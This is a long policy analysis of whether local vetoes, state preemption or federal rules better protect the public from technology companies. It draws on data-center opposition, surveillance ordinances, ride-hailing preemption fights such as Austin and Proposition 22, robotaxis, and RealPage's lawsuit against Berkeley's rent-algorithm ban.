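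An ordinance of this kind puts the formal burden on the police department, although a vendor that wants the sale has good reason to help. With data centers, the developer has to persuade the town directly. Zhang argues in *Democracy vs. data centers* that opposition forces developers to explain who will use a building and whether demand will last. In China, where developers meet little resistance, many data centers run well below capacity. But Zhang also reports that Chinese local governments subsidised these projects, often without considering the obstacles. Local control brings scrutiny only if residents can object and officials have to listen.

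### What residents would have without it

Some commentators value the veto mainly for what residents could get in exchange for giving it up. In *The AI curse* (2026), the legal scholar Holmes argues that local permission is one of the last forms of leverage citizens have, because data centers need it along with land, water and electricity. Zhang points out that Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI systems or which products they release. In the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, the organiser Astra Taylor calls data centers "local chokepoints" and says people need leverage before they can have democratic control.

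It isn't clear how far this leverage extends. A county can bargain over its own water or electricity bills, but it can influence how a company trains its models only if the company badly needs that site or if many counties make the same demand. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that the focus on data centers obscures the wider power of AI companies. Holly Buck, an environmental scholar whom the interviewer quotes to Taylor, objects that a moratorium would push the burdens to places with weaker protections. She would prefer to regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but doubts that it will come without pressure.

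Holmes adds that local permission gives residents leverage only while someone needs it. A determined government could force the sale of the land through eminent domain or remove local authority over where data centers go. Many defenders of local power therefore distrust promises of a better decision at a higher level. They expect towns to lose their say before anything replaces it.

The National League of Cities' *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025) warned that federal preemption would leave residents "without protection", particularly because no comprehensive federal framework existed. The National Association of Counties' *Congress nears agreement on comprehensive framework for autonomous vehicles* made the same argument about earlier legislation, warning that preemption without meaningful safety standards could create a "safety vacuum where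 no one can act".

These associations represent officials who would lose power, so their opposition is unsurprising. But their argument is serious, because they compare local approval with what Congress is likely to pass, not with an ideal national regulator. The argument would be much weaker if the law that replaced local approval set strong standards and gave residents a hearing, and it hardly applies to a federal minimum that local governments could exceed.

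### The conditions that supporters attach

EFF warns that councils may become "mere rubber stamps" that make an agency's decision look democratic, so it opposes making approval the default. It recommends Oakland's ordinance, which requires the council to reject a technology if an alternative could achieve the same goal for less money or with less harm to civil liberties. EFF also wants an expert body to advise the council and a yearly decision on whether each system should continue. It would let agencies skip prior approval only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. EFF argues that police could invoke the exception at any large protest if threats to property also counted.

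Residents also need a way to enforce the ordinance. Under the ACLU's model, anyone can sue over a violation, and the city pays a successful plaintiff's reasonable legal fees. EFF opposes requiring residents to warn the city first and drop the case if it complies, because agencies could then ignore the law until someone threatened to sue. It also criticises capping those fees far below the real cost of a case.

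Supporters disagree about how strict ordinances should be. The *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, a model law from the Policing Project at New York University, simplifies some of the ACLU's requirements so that more places will adopt it. A strict ordinance protects nobody if the town refuses to pass it, but an agency may find it easy to claim public approval under a lenient one.

Writers on AI localism also have reservations about it. Verhulst and Sloane warn that close local networks can lead to regulatory capture and that uncoordinated rules can hold back useful technology. Marcucci and colleagues say that local governance isn't automatically good and that cities still need national policy. Verhulst and Chwalisz favour citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen at random and have ample time to learn about the subject, whereas at an evening meeting whoever turns up gets three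 minutes to speak.

Cities may also lack the expertise to question what they buy. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) found that scarce resources and dependence on vendors shape how American cities govern AI, and that none of the cities it examined developed complex systems entirely in-house. A council in that position may have to rely on the vendor to explain the system it is voting on.

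### Findings that would undermine the case

If councils with strong ordinances approved nearly every request unchanged, residents would have a hearing but no real veto. Supporters also say that people without money can use this veto. That claim would be hard to defend if almost all refusals came from towns with many lawyers, engineers and people with free evenings.

To work as a veto, a refusal must also withstand a lawsuit. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan (population 3,000), voted against a data center, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. If that became the usual result, a local vote would do little more than delay firms that can afford to go to court.

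The firms' lobbying is also evidence. The comparison with tobacco would fail if they spent heavily to keep decisions with the towns while opposing strong state or federal rules. And if states that took over these decisions gave residents adequate notice and paid for them to take part, objectors might win more often before one state agency than before 200 councils.

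## The case that local vetoes serve organised incumbents and wider rules serve the public

Uber and Lyft, like the tobacco companies, preferred to deal with states. According to Mobility Lab, a transport research group, they lobbied legislatures across the country to override city and county rules on ride-hailing, which were often stricter. But a firm's dislike of local rules doesn't show that those rules serve the public. Several free-market institutes favoured state laws because they thought cities were protecting taxi firms from competition.

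People who extend this argument to AI think local approval favours groups already organised in a town, such as the taxi trade, a union, the police department or the homeowners near a building site. An outside firm can lose to these groups even when it has far more money. The others who lose out are scattered: people who would have taken a robotaxi, disabled travellers, residents of the next town, and companies too small to employ a lobbyist.

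### How a taxi company got a veto

Ken Leininger had driven for years for Yellow Cab, the only taxi company in Little Rock, Arkansas, when he founded a rival in 2015. City law required him to prove there was demand Yellow Cab couldn't meet and that a new company wouldn't reduce its profits. The city had to notify Yellow Cab of each application and let it testify, and in practice any objection was enough to block the application. Leininger sued, and a court struck down the law as unconstitutional. His story appears in *Regulatory Overdrive* (Staley, Annis and Kelly, 2018), a study published by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that helped him sue.

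In Milwaukee, taxi owners persuaded officials in the early 1990s to cap the number of permits and make them transferable. A permit that originally cost $85 sold for $150,000 by 2012, more than the median house in the city. The largest company held over half the permits and charged drivers more than $1,000 a week to lease a cab. Three drivers won a lawsuit against the cap, the council later repealed it, and the price of a permit fell to $400. The cap's long survival fits Olson's argument, since it cost each passenger a little and was worth a great deal to a few owners.

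Staley and colleagues also compared 44 large American cities. In the typical city, the three biggest taxi companies owned about 61% of the cabs. Ownership was more concentrated where companies needed a permit and where the law explicitly made applicants prove a public need. Staley and colleagues acknowledge that dominant companies may have demanded these rules, so the rules may be a result of concentration as well as a cause. New York doesn't fit the pattern. It capped the number of cabs, yet its three largest companies owned only 0.3% of them. A New York medallion, the permit for one cab, still once sold for over $1 million, according to the magazine Vital City, so a cap can evidently protect many small owners as well as a monopoly.

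The institutes concluded that states should take over ride-hailing regulation. Mississippi did so in 2016, overriding an ordinance that its capital, Jackson, had just passed. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy defends that decision by arguing that cities had long used taxi rules to limit competition and would probably treat ride-hailing the same way. The Mercatus Center's *Ridesharing Offers Reason to Rethink Taxi Regulations* gives the example of Nassau County, New York, where most members of the taxi board worked in the industry and its chairman owned several cab companies. In a 2017 poll, at least 72% of respondents in every region of New York State favoured ride-hailing.

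The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Replacing Ridesharing Red Tape with a Red Carpet* proposed banning all municipal rules on ride-hailing and taxis except public-safety rules about drivers. That exception could be hard to apply, because the same rule could both protect passengers and burden competitors. Cities that fingerprinted drivers cited passenger safety, while the Mercatus Center calls the checks obsolete and a way to raise competitors' costs.

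### Who is organised in a town

Taxi companies are only one such group. The political scientist Sarah Anzia, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Rich White Residents and Interest Groups Rule Local Politics* (2020), says the five most active interest groups in American cities are chambers of commerce, property developers, neighbourhood associations, police unions and firefighters' unions. Carreri, Teso and Yu (2025) found that police unions donated in 44% of the mayoral elections they studied in cities of more than 200,000 people.

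If firms had an advantage simply because they are firms, they should do about equally well with cameras and robotaxis. If local organisation matters more, a camera company should do better because the police want its product, and a robotaxi company should struggle wherever drivers have a strong union. Data centers should also be built near people who have no neighbourhood association.

Organised groups can also use a veto to bargain for themselves. Hankinson, Magazinnik and Weissman describe how unions and community groups use their political power to negotiate particular benefits from housing developers. A community benefit agreement for a data center could likewise bring jobs or a new park to the groups that negotiate it, while other households put up with the noise.

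### What many sets of rules cost a small company

In the invented example, a firm that entered 200 towns spent $25,000 per town, while a firm that stopped at ten spent $120,000 per town. Critics of piecemeal approval see this lower spending per town as the large firm's advantage over residents, and it is also an advantage over smaller firms.

*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) simulates a start-up with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The extra $400,000 is 20% of its revenue and turns a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. A company with ten times the revenue pays the same extra amount, but its margin falls only from 22% to 20%.

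Wu and Liu ran a self-driving start-up, PerceptIn, and report that compliance cost it $344,000 per deployment on average, against $150,000 for research and development. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary that calls for federal preemption, misleadingly presents the $344,000 as the cost of American AI regulation and compares it with a budget of $10,000. The $10,000 was PerceptIn's budget for a European city project that ended up costing $200,000, and Wu and Liu's other two detailed cases are from China and Japan. The Fortune writers, who work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, also credit the simulation to Harvard Kennedy School researchers, perhaps because the school's student policy review published a version of the paper.

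PerceptIn's difficulties came largely from missing rules. In China it had to invent its own tests because regulators had no standard, and in the European city each answer from its engineers prompted another round of questions. A law that only stopped cities from regulating would not have given the company a test to pass. Wu and Liu themselves want a specialised agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

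Advocates for American start-ups complain more directly about inconsistent rules. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in that year's sessions, and argues that inconsistency burdens start-ups more than any single rule does. Evidence of the total cost is thin. A trade group for small developers, quoted by S&P Global, warned of significant disruption but said that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". Both groups are talking about state laws. Town rules could be far more numerous, though many small companies will never need permission from more than a few towns.

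A local rule can even help small companies if the large ones refuse to accept it. When Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in 2016 over fingerprint checks, ten smaller companies moved in and seemed not to object to the checks, Marketplace (2016) reported. After a state law led Uber and Lyft to return a year later, weekly rides at RideAustin, a local nonprofit, fell from 59,000 to 22,000 within weeks, partly because students had left for the summer. Another small company, Fare, closed its Austin service. Passengers, however, had benefited less than the small companies while Uber and Lyft were away. The Texas Tribune's *Ride-hailing nonprofit struggles to survive in Austin* (2017) describes a survey in which only 40% of respondents had switched to another ride-hailing company. The rest made similar trips some other way, such as by driving themselves.

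### Effects that cross the town line

A council answers to its own voters, but its decisions also affect other people. Suppose robotaxis would cost the invented town's 60,000 residents $10 each in extra traffic and be worth $4 each to 300,000 people in the surrounding towns. Refusing them would spare the council's voters a $600,000 loss but deny the neighbours $1.2 million in benefits. A council could also have good reason to approve a data center that brought its town $600,000 in taxes but raised the neighbours' electricity bills by $1.2 million.

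Refusals also add up along a route. If a trip to hospital crosses five towns and each has a 90% chance of allowing robotaxis, the chance that all five allow them is 59%. Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments* reports that supporters of Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on app-based drivers, made a similar point, saying that 58 counties and more than 480 cities couldn't each set separate requirements.

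A town achieves less by refusing plate readers, because its drivers still pass cameras in the next town, where they had no vote on the policy. Only a rule covering both towns would protect them.

### Benefits that nobody comes to claim

The robotaxi company Waymo tested eight cars in New York City from August 2025 to March 2026, each with a specialist behind the wheel. According to Vital City, the city's transport department said no collisions were reported, but the mayor's administration has not renewed the permits since they expired. One drivers' organisation claims 28,000 members, and another says it represents more than 80,000. The people who might gain most from robotaxis live far from the subway, as 43% of residents outside Manhattan did in 2016. Someone in the Bronx who would have taken a robotaxi to Queens has never had the chance, so they have little reason to follow the dispute.

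It isn't certain how much safety the city is giving up. Researchers at Hunter College reported in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's professional drivers, then retracted the figure within days because of problems in the crash data. Vital City considers the comparison still open, but notes that nobody has found Waymo at fault in a crash that caused a death or serious injury. The right comparison is also with an average driver if the robotaxi replaces a trip the passenger would have driven, and with a professional driver if it replaces a cab ride.

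These people have some representation, because Waymo earns money by carrying passengers and can lobby for permission to do so. But a company has less reason to lobby on behalf of a pedestrian who would have avoided an injury, or a wheelchair user whose ride costs the company more than the fare. Disability groups have disagreed about whether cities should have more power over robotaxis.

### A ceiling or a floor

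Some people who want wider rules want a ceiling, so that a company that follows the state or national rule can operate everywhere. Others want a floor that states and towns may exceed, and a public body with the money to enforce it. The two positions are easy to confuse, and the arguments above don't all support the same one.

| Problem | What a ceiling would do | What a floor would do |
|---|---|---|
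| Local incumbents keep newcomers out | Remove their veto | Leave it in place |
| Small companies face many sets of rules | Replace them with one | Help only where towns accept the minimum |
| A town's decision harms its neighbours | Help if the uniform rule is strict enough | Protect them up to the minimum |
| Nobody claims lost safety or access | Open towns that would have refused | Help only if the minimum includes a right to the service |

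Someone who mainly worries about taxi companies should therefore want a ceiling, and someone who mainly worries about plate readers should want a floor.

The White House and much of the technology industry want federal AI rules that states cannot exceed. The administration's March 2026 framework seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. CCIA, which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) focuses more on start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech".

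The *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes only to preempt some state laws temporarily while Congress writes a national framework. That order would be unusual because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress doesn't typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. If Congress never finished the framework, companies would be exempt from those state laws with very little regulation to replace them.

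The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues for a federal minimum that states can exceed. Its November 2025 paper, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, called for federal bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and for states to remain free to go further. Representative Lori Trahan took a similar position a year later, when she announced that a House bill she co-sponsors would leave more protective state laws in place. That bill covers only developers of the largest models, so it would hardly affect a town's vote on cameras. The Center for American Progress wants "enforceable" protections but offers no plan to pay for them.

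Either approach can fail if the regulator is weak. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024) analysed a bill that would have let large cities cap robotaxi numbers and fares, but not ban the cars. It recommended removing those powers, partly because apps already show passengers the price and congestion charges would reduce traffic more precisely than a cap. But it also described serious failures by the state. After a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise drove over a pedestrian, regulators did not suspend the company's permit until 24 days later, when they had discovered that it hadn't shown them the full video. The analysis still favoured state regulation, but a city that saw these failures might reasonably want its own powers.

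### Why the largest firms want one rule

The main reply to this position is that the companies asking for uniform rules are often the largest, and they tend to ask for a ceiling on regulation. The Center for American Progress accepts that small firms may struggle with a patchwork of rules, but says large ones would gain at least as much from preemption. A company that wanted only consistency would accept a strict national rule, but the Center points out that the industry has often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given it a single standard.

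Large companies sometimes support statewide rules, and a strict rule can protect incumbents just as a lenient one can. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that requires outside audits of the most advanced models starting in 2028, although it had opposed similar efforts before. Engine worries that this kind of law suits the biggest developers and burdens the start-ups that build on their models.

Robotaxis provide some evidence that incumbents can still influence decisions made above the local level. Unions have defeated robotaxi bills in many states, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Uber, which once fought city taxi rules, now wants laws that require networks to include human drivers as well as robotaxis. Such laws would stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. This doesn't mean that uniform rules are bad for the public. Leininger had a commercial interest in ending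 Yellow Cab's monopoly, but passengers in Little Rock could benefit too.

### Telling the two theories of capture apart

Critics of piecemeal approval and defenders of wider rules both accept Olson's point that scattered people tend to lose, but they disagree about who wins. The critics expect the winner to be a company that has made the same pitch in many towns, while the defenders expect it to be a group that has dealt with the same council for years. Yellow Cab was a repeat player in Galanter's sense through its dealings in Little Rock alone, and it got direct notice of each new proposal, which residents usually don't.

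Comparing towns could help settle this. If places with no taxi trade or drivers' union refused robotaxis as often as places that have them, incumbents would be a poor explanation for the refusals. The small-company argument would be weaker if state preemption usually left a market with fewer small firms, as it did in Austin. And if people far from the subway mostly agreed with their council's refusal once they knew the likely fares and the safety record, it would be hard to say that the veto had been used against them.

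## Whether local wins last: ridesharing, state preemption and lawsuits

A council's refusal protects residents only while it stands. A company that dislikes the refusal can ask the state to take the decision away from the city, or it can sue. Uber and Lyft turned to state governments across most of the United States between 2014 and 2017. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, sued Berkeley, California, in 2025.

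*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), the fullest account of the ride-hailing campaign, found that in about four years 41 states took away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Two groups that campaign for workers, the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families, published the report and accuse the companies in its subtitle of having bought, bullied and bamboozled their way to deregulation.

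Other counts are close. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) put the number at 37 that May. By August the institute counted 33 states that explicitly overrode local rules and seven that partly did, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018).

The labour groups based their explanation of how this happened on narrower evidence. They read lobbying records, emails and press reports from six states and wrote case studies of four: Florida, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. They chose states partly because the companies had been active there, so their explanation may not apply where a legislature passed a bill with little argument.

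### From launch to state law

In these cases the companies usually started without permission, as some e-scooter firms did later. Pennsylvania's regulators ordered Uber to stop and sought $11.3 million for more than 120,000 violations. Uber settled for $3.5 million in 2017, or less than $30 a violation. In Philadelphia, parking officials booked rides through the app and impounded the cars that came. Uber promised to cover its drivers' fines and began blocking requests from people it linked to the parking authority. Ten months later it still had no legal right to operate in the city, where it had more than 12,000 drivers.

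Free rides and sign-up bonuses meanwhile built a base of riders who would miss the service. When a council proposed rules, the company could reach all of these riders through the app. In January 2016 the chair of Miami-Dade County's commission, Jean Monestime, proposed similar rules for taxis and ride-hailing. Uber emailed every rider in the area a link for writing to their own commissioner, with Monestime copied on each message. Monestime withdrew the proposal, and a bill that Uber supported went forward.

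Riders are a diffuse group, but the company organised them at very little cost per person because it already had their contact details and needed only a click from each. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016), a draft article on companies of this kind, reports that in New York the company also offered free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at City Hall. This offer was close to the members-only reward that Olson thought large groups needed. Nobody had similar contact details for the bus passengers and pedestrians who might lose from the extra traffic.

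If the messages failed, the companies could threaten to leave. While Miami-Dade's commissioners debated their rules, Uber and Lyft suspended service in neighbouring Broward County until it passed the ordinance the companies wanted. In Texas, one or both companies suspended service in Austin, Corpus Christi, Galveston, Houston and Midland. Uber told riders in Galveston that the city had banned it, although a smaller company, Get Me, continued to operate there under the same rules.

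The last step was a state law, which the company often helped to write. A Florida senator's staff emailed Uber the first version of a bill and called it "our Uber language". In 2016 Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Many of these were contract lobbyists, who typically have other clients, so the count overstates how many people were working on ride-hailing at any one time. The companies also lobbied cities heavily, accounting for 30% of all recorded lobbying contacts with city officials in Portland, Oregon, in 2015.

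Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), independent scholars who studied Uber in cities, state legislatures and courts, describe much the same sequence in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. They cite the labour groups' report but also compiled their own data. In their account, Uber first disregarded the existing rules, and lawmakers then wrote separate rules for ride-hailing and left the old ones in place for taxis. They call this "challenger capture" because the newcomer, rather than the established industry, largely got the regulation it wanted.

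Collier and colleagues differ from the labour groups in how they describe the riders' role. Borkholder and colleagues emphasise deception and document several misleading messages. Collier and colleagues instead describe "surrogate representation", in which riders and drivers had no independent power and relied on whichever company found it useful to speak for them. Riders gained more from this than drivers did, presumably because Uber, like its riders, wanted the service to continue but did not want to pay drivers more.

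*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) places Uber, Airbnb and Tesla among companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. Those most likely to try this are well funded, able to expand quickly and in close touch with their users. They make the dispute as public as they can, whereas older corporate lobbying relied on quiet access to officials. The strategy doesn't always work. The paper's 2016 draft mentions investors who spent more than $20 million on a ballot measure that would have given them the sole right to grow recreational marijuana in Ohio, and lost.

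### Austin's vote and the Texas law

Austin's residents won about as clear a victory over a technology company as a city can offer. Lyft and UberX, Uber's cheaper service, launched there illegally in the first half of 2014, and the council passed temporary rules that autumn. While the council worked on permanent rules, Uber added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy. The option was named after Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's mobility committee. The council nonetheless voted in December 2015 to require fingerprint checks for drivers.

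The companies then spent $8.6 million, about $200 for each vote they received, on a campaign to replace the ordinance by popular vote. On 7 May 2016 Austin's voters sided with the council, 56% to 44%. Two days later both companies stopped operating in the city.

When the Texas legislature next met, in 2017, Uber had 26 lobbyists working on House Bill 100, which would move ride-hailing rules to the state. Austin's mayor testified against it, as did officials or representatives from Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio. The governor signed it on 29 May, according to Ballotpedia. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute had counted 20 cities whose ordinances the bill would replace. The law did not require fingerprinting or limit drivers' daily working hours, and it ended the fees that cities had collected.

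The state law also cost less to win. Uber and Lyft spent between $2.7 million and $5.2 million on lobbying in Texas during the 2015 session, all of 2016 and the first half of 2017, based on the ranges in their disclosures. That is between $130,000 and $260,000 for each of the 20 cities, compared with the $8.6 million they spent on the campaign they lost in Austin. These figures leave out the fares both companies gave up during their year away from Austin, which may have been part of the cost of persuading legislators that there was a crisis to solve.

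It is less clear how badly the companies needed the law. Borkholder and colleagues report that Uber repeatedly threatened to leave Houston over fingerprinting but won concessions and stayed. The Transportation Institute noted in 2017 that companies were complying with local rules in dozens of Texas cities, and doubted that such rules had much slowed the industry's growth nationally.

### Cities that kept some of their power

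Some of the largest cities kept more control. Mobility Lab reports that state laws in New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Nevada left specific powers over ride-hailing with New York City, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Las Vegas. According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, one practical reason is that cities where many people hail cabs in the street may need a local regulator to prevent an oversupply of drivers and unfair fares. Large cities also elect many more state legislators than smaller ones do.

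In 2015, New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth in the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait, and City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan. The city council imposed a cap three years later, in 2018, and the city set minimum pay for drivers later that year. A city whose state had taken away its powers in the meantime could not have tried again.

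Portland kept its power to regulate ridesharing partly by luck. A state bill to override Oregon cities' ridesharing rules was pending in 2017 when the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city inspectors and deny them rides. The bill failed. Portland's own audit found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement staff during 16 days of illegal operation.

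Alaska and Alabama are unusual in letting local governments ban ride-hailing but not regulate or tax it. A council there can't demand wheelchair-accessible cars or trip data unless it is willing to threaten a ban on a service that many of its residents use.

**Seattle and Minneapolis**

Drivers in Seattle had help from a proxy group, Local 117 of the Teamsters union. In the city's first attempt at regulation, in March 2014, the council limited each company to 150 drivers on the road at once. Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, spent more than $1.5 million collecting signatures for a referendum, and the city dropped the limit before anyone voted. The next year the council unanimously gave drivers the right to bargain collectively, and a 2017 bill to override the city died in the state senate.

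A lawsuit by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, kept the bargaining law from producing a contract. In 2020, Seattle set minimum pay for drivers instead. Two years later, Washington State adopted a pay floor, with higher rates for trips in Seattle, along with paid sick leave. In return, cities lost most of their power to make new ride-hailing rules, though Seattle's drivers kept much of what the city had won for them. Uber, Lyft and the Teamsters local all supported this compromise.

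Something similar happened in Minneapolis. In March 2024 the city council overrode the mayor's veto and required companies to pay drivers at least $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft said they would leave. In May the Minnesota legislature barred cities from setting drivers' pay and adopted a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute. For a ten-mile trip that takes 20 minutes, the city's rule would have guaranteed a driver $24.20. The state's rule guarantees $19.00, but it also covers drivers who never enter Minneapolis.

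Without the city's vote, there would probably have been no state minimum to negotiate over. A local win can therefore still be worth something after the state overrides it, as long as someone represents the winners at the state capitol. Austin's voters had their mayor to argue for them, but no organisation that legislators from the rest of Texas needed to satisfy.

### Proposition 22

In California the companies' main obstacle was the legislature, which passed a law in 2019 that would have made many drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that classed drivers as independent contractors and promised them minimum earnings and help with health insurance. The companies spent more than $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and about 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020. About ten million people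 voted in favour, so the companies spent around $20 per vote, a tenth of what the losing side had spent per vote in Austin.

According to Ballotpedia, the measure also let only the state, not local governments, set rules on drivers' pay, scheduling, benefits and licensing, and on their rights when a company ends their contract. A county judge struck down the whole measure in August 2021, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023, and in July 2024 the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the measure.

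The companies won Proposition 22 by a wider margin than they lost by in Austin. The vote was heavily publicised, so it doesn't fit easily with the idea that companies win at higher levels because the public isn't paying attention. Their money may explain the win, or voters may have believed that drivers were better off as contractors. Voters were also deciding different questions, passengers' safety in Austin and mostly other people's jobs in California.

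### What drivers, riders and taxi owners paid and gained

Most riders gained, and even Borkholder and colleagues, who are hostile to the companies, attribute some of the companies' rapid growth to frustration with taxis and public transport. Riders mainly lost the protection of local safety rules, and it is hard to say how much that protection was worth. Riders who use wheelchairs have more reason to object, because most state laws contain no enforceable access requirement. Many require a company without a suitable car only to refer the passenger to someone who has one. New York City and Portland, which kept their power to regulate the companies, required them to provide accessible rides within a reasonable time.

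Taxi owners lost the most. Taxi trips in Los Angeles fell by nearly 30% in the three years after ride-hailing arrived, and in San Francisco ride-hailing companies came to make about twelve times as many trips a day as taxis. Taxis often remained under the old local rules, though Fort Worth and Washington, DC, removed many of them so that both kinds of company could compete on similar terms. Some of the income owners lost had come at passengers' expense, through caps on permits, but the loss was still hard on drivers who had borrowed to buy permits at the old price.

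Ride-hailing drivers got work that was easy to start but gave up most employee rights. By 2018, half the states had laws that presumed or stated that drivers were not employees. Experts cited by the labour groups estimate that treating them as employees would raise the companies' operating costs by 30%. Borkholder and colleagues found no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida and Texas at which anyone from the companies or the legislature had raised drivers' employment status.

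Drivers have since won back some of what they lost, mostly through state law. Besides the pay floors in Washington and Minnesota, Massachusetts voters gave drivers the right to unionise in 2024, and California's legislature did so in 2025 while leaving them as contractors. These laws did not give cities back the power to regulate ridesharing. In 2026, a driver who wants better terms generally needs a union or another organised ally that can campaign across a whole state, because a city council can do little to help. Texas has since taken control of robotaxis from its cities, much as states did with ridesharing.

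### Why the companies preferred the state

What happened in Austin supports the view that the ridesharing companies wanted preemption because they feared losing in the cities. So does the labour groups' report, according to which taxi companies, drivers' groups and disability organisations had long-standing relationships with city officials but rarely had the same access to state legislators. These opponents were strongest in the cities, which fits what defenders of local approval say about residents. It fits the theory of organised incumbents just as well, because the opponents included taxi companies.

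The companies also had reasons other than fear to turn to the states. In Texas, passing one state law cost less than a single city campaign. State and federal law generally determine whether a driver is an employee, so Uber would have needed the states' help even if every city council in the country had welcomed it.

Timing helps somewhat to separate these explanations. Colorado passed the first statewide framework in 2014, and it overrode any future city rules. The companies evidently sought protection without waiting to lose locally. They also won many of the local fights, including those in Miami-Dade and Broward and the first ones in Seattle and New York. Uber was therefore in a stronger position than the tobacco industry, which the tobacco lobbyist said could never win at the local level.

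The ride-hailing record is therefore poor evidence that firms beat residents in city halls, and only moderate evidence that they were afraid to face them there. It is much better evidence that a city's rule lasted where the city kept its legal powers, and that part of the rule survived where a union could bargain at the state level. Critics of piecemeal approval tend to count the cost of winning in each town, but residents may also have to pay for a second campaign in the state capital, where Uber had hired lobbyists before most residents knew there was a bill.

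Comparing states would test this further. If legislatures preempted just as readily in states where no city had passed a strict ordinance, fear of local votes would explain little. If they preempted mainly after a city had won, the defenders of local approval would have a stronger case.

### Suing the city instead

A company can overturn a local decision in court without persuading any legislator, and the expense of defending the decision may be enough to make the local government drop it. In March 2025 Berkeley banned software that uses competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Supporters of such bans see the software as a way to fix prices. RealPage, which calls its product "rental advice", sued on 2 April, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech.

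On 16 April, a judge declined to block Berkeley's ban on AI rent pricing before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban*, 2025). The city council still suspended the ban until March 2026. City Attorney Farimah Brown said the suspension was meant to reduce litigation costs and make a settlement easier (*Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms*, 2025).

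That November, after discussions with RealPage, Brown proposed a narrower ban. It covered competitors' data only if the data was nonpublic and less than 90 days old. Companies could still train models on such data as long as the software didn't use it when calculating a recommendation for a Berkeley landlord. The proposal also removed the council's original finding that the software had contributed to double-digit rent increases, leaving a statement that such programs had "been reported as having an impact" on rental markets. Tenants could still sue landlords for up to $1,000 per apartment per month and recover their legal fees if they won.

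RealPage dropped the case on 14 January 2026 and cannot sue over the same claims again. The ban took effect that month, about nine months late. Brown's memo doesn't give the cost of the defence. A council considering a similar ban won't know in advance what its own defence would cost, which may make the threat of a lawsuit more effective.

A RealPage lobbyist made that threat to Portland's council in April 2025, telling councillors that a ban could bring "lengthy and expensive court cases for the city". Willamette Week's *Morillo Pauses AI Software Ban Proposal Amid Berkeley Lawsuit Over Similar Policy* (2025) reports that on 16 April, the day of the hearing in the Berkeley case, Councillor Angelita Morillo withdrew a proposed ban to see how the lawsuit went. Dozens of people had signed up to testify on the proposal. Nagaram's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated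 Its Free Speech*, written for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, recounts that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, cited the continuing litigation when he vetoed a statewide ban.

The effect did not last in Portland. *Portland City Council to vote on proposal to ban rent-setting software* (Zielinski, 2025) reported that Morillo's office reworded the proposal to make it harder to challenge and to meet some landlords' objections, and that the council took it up again in November. The ban has been in force since February 2026. *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm's briefing for landlords, lists 13 local bans in effect by August 2026. Eleven of them, including Berkeley's, took effect after RealPage sued.

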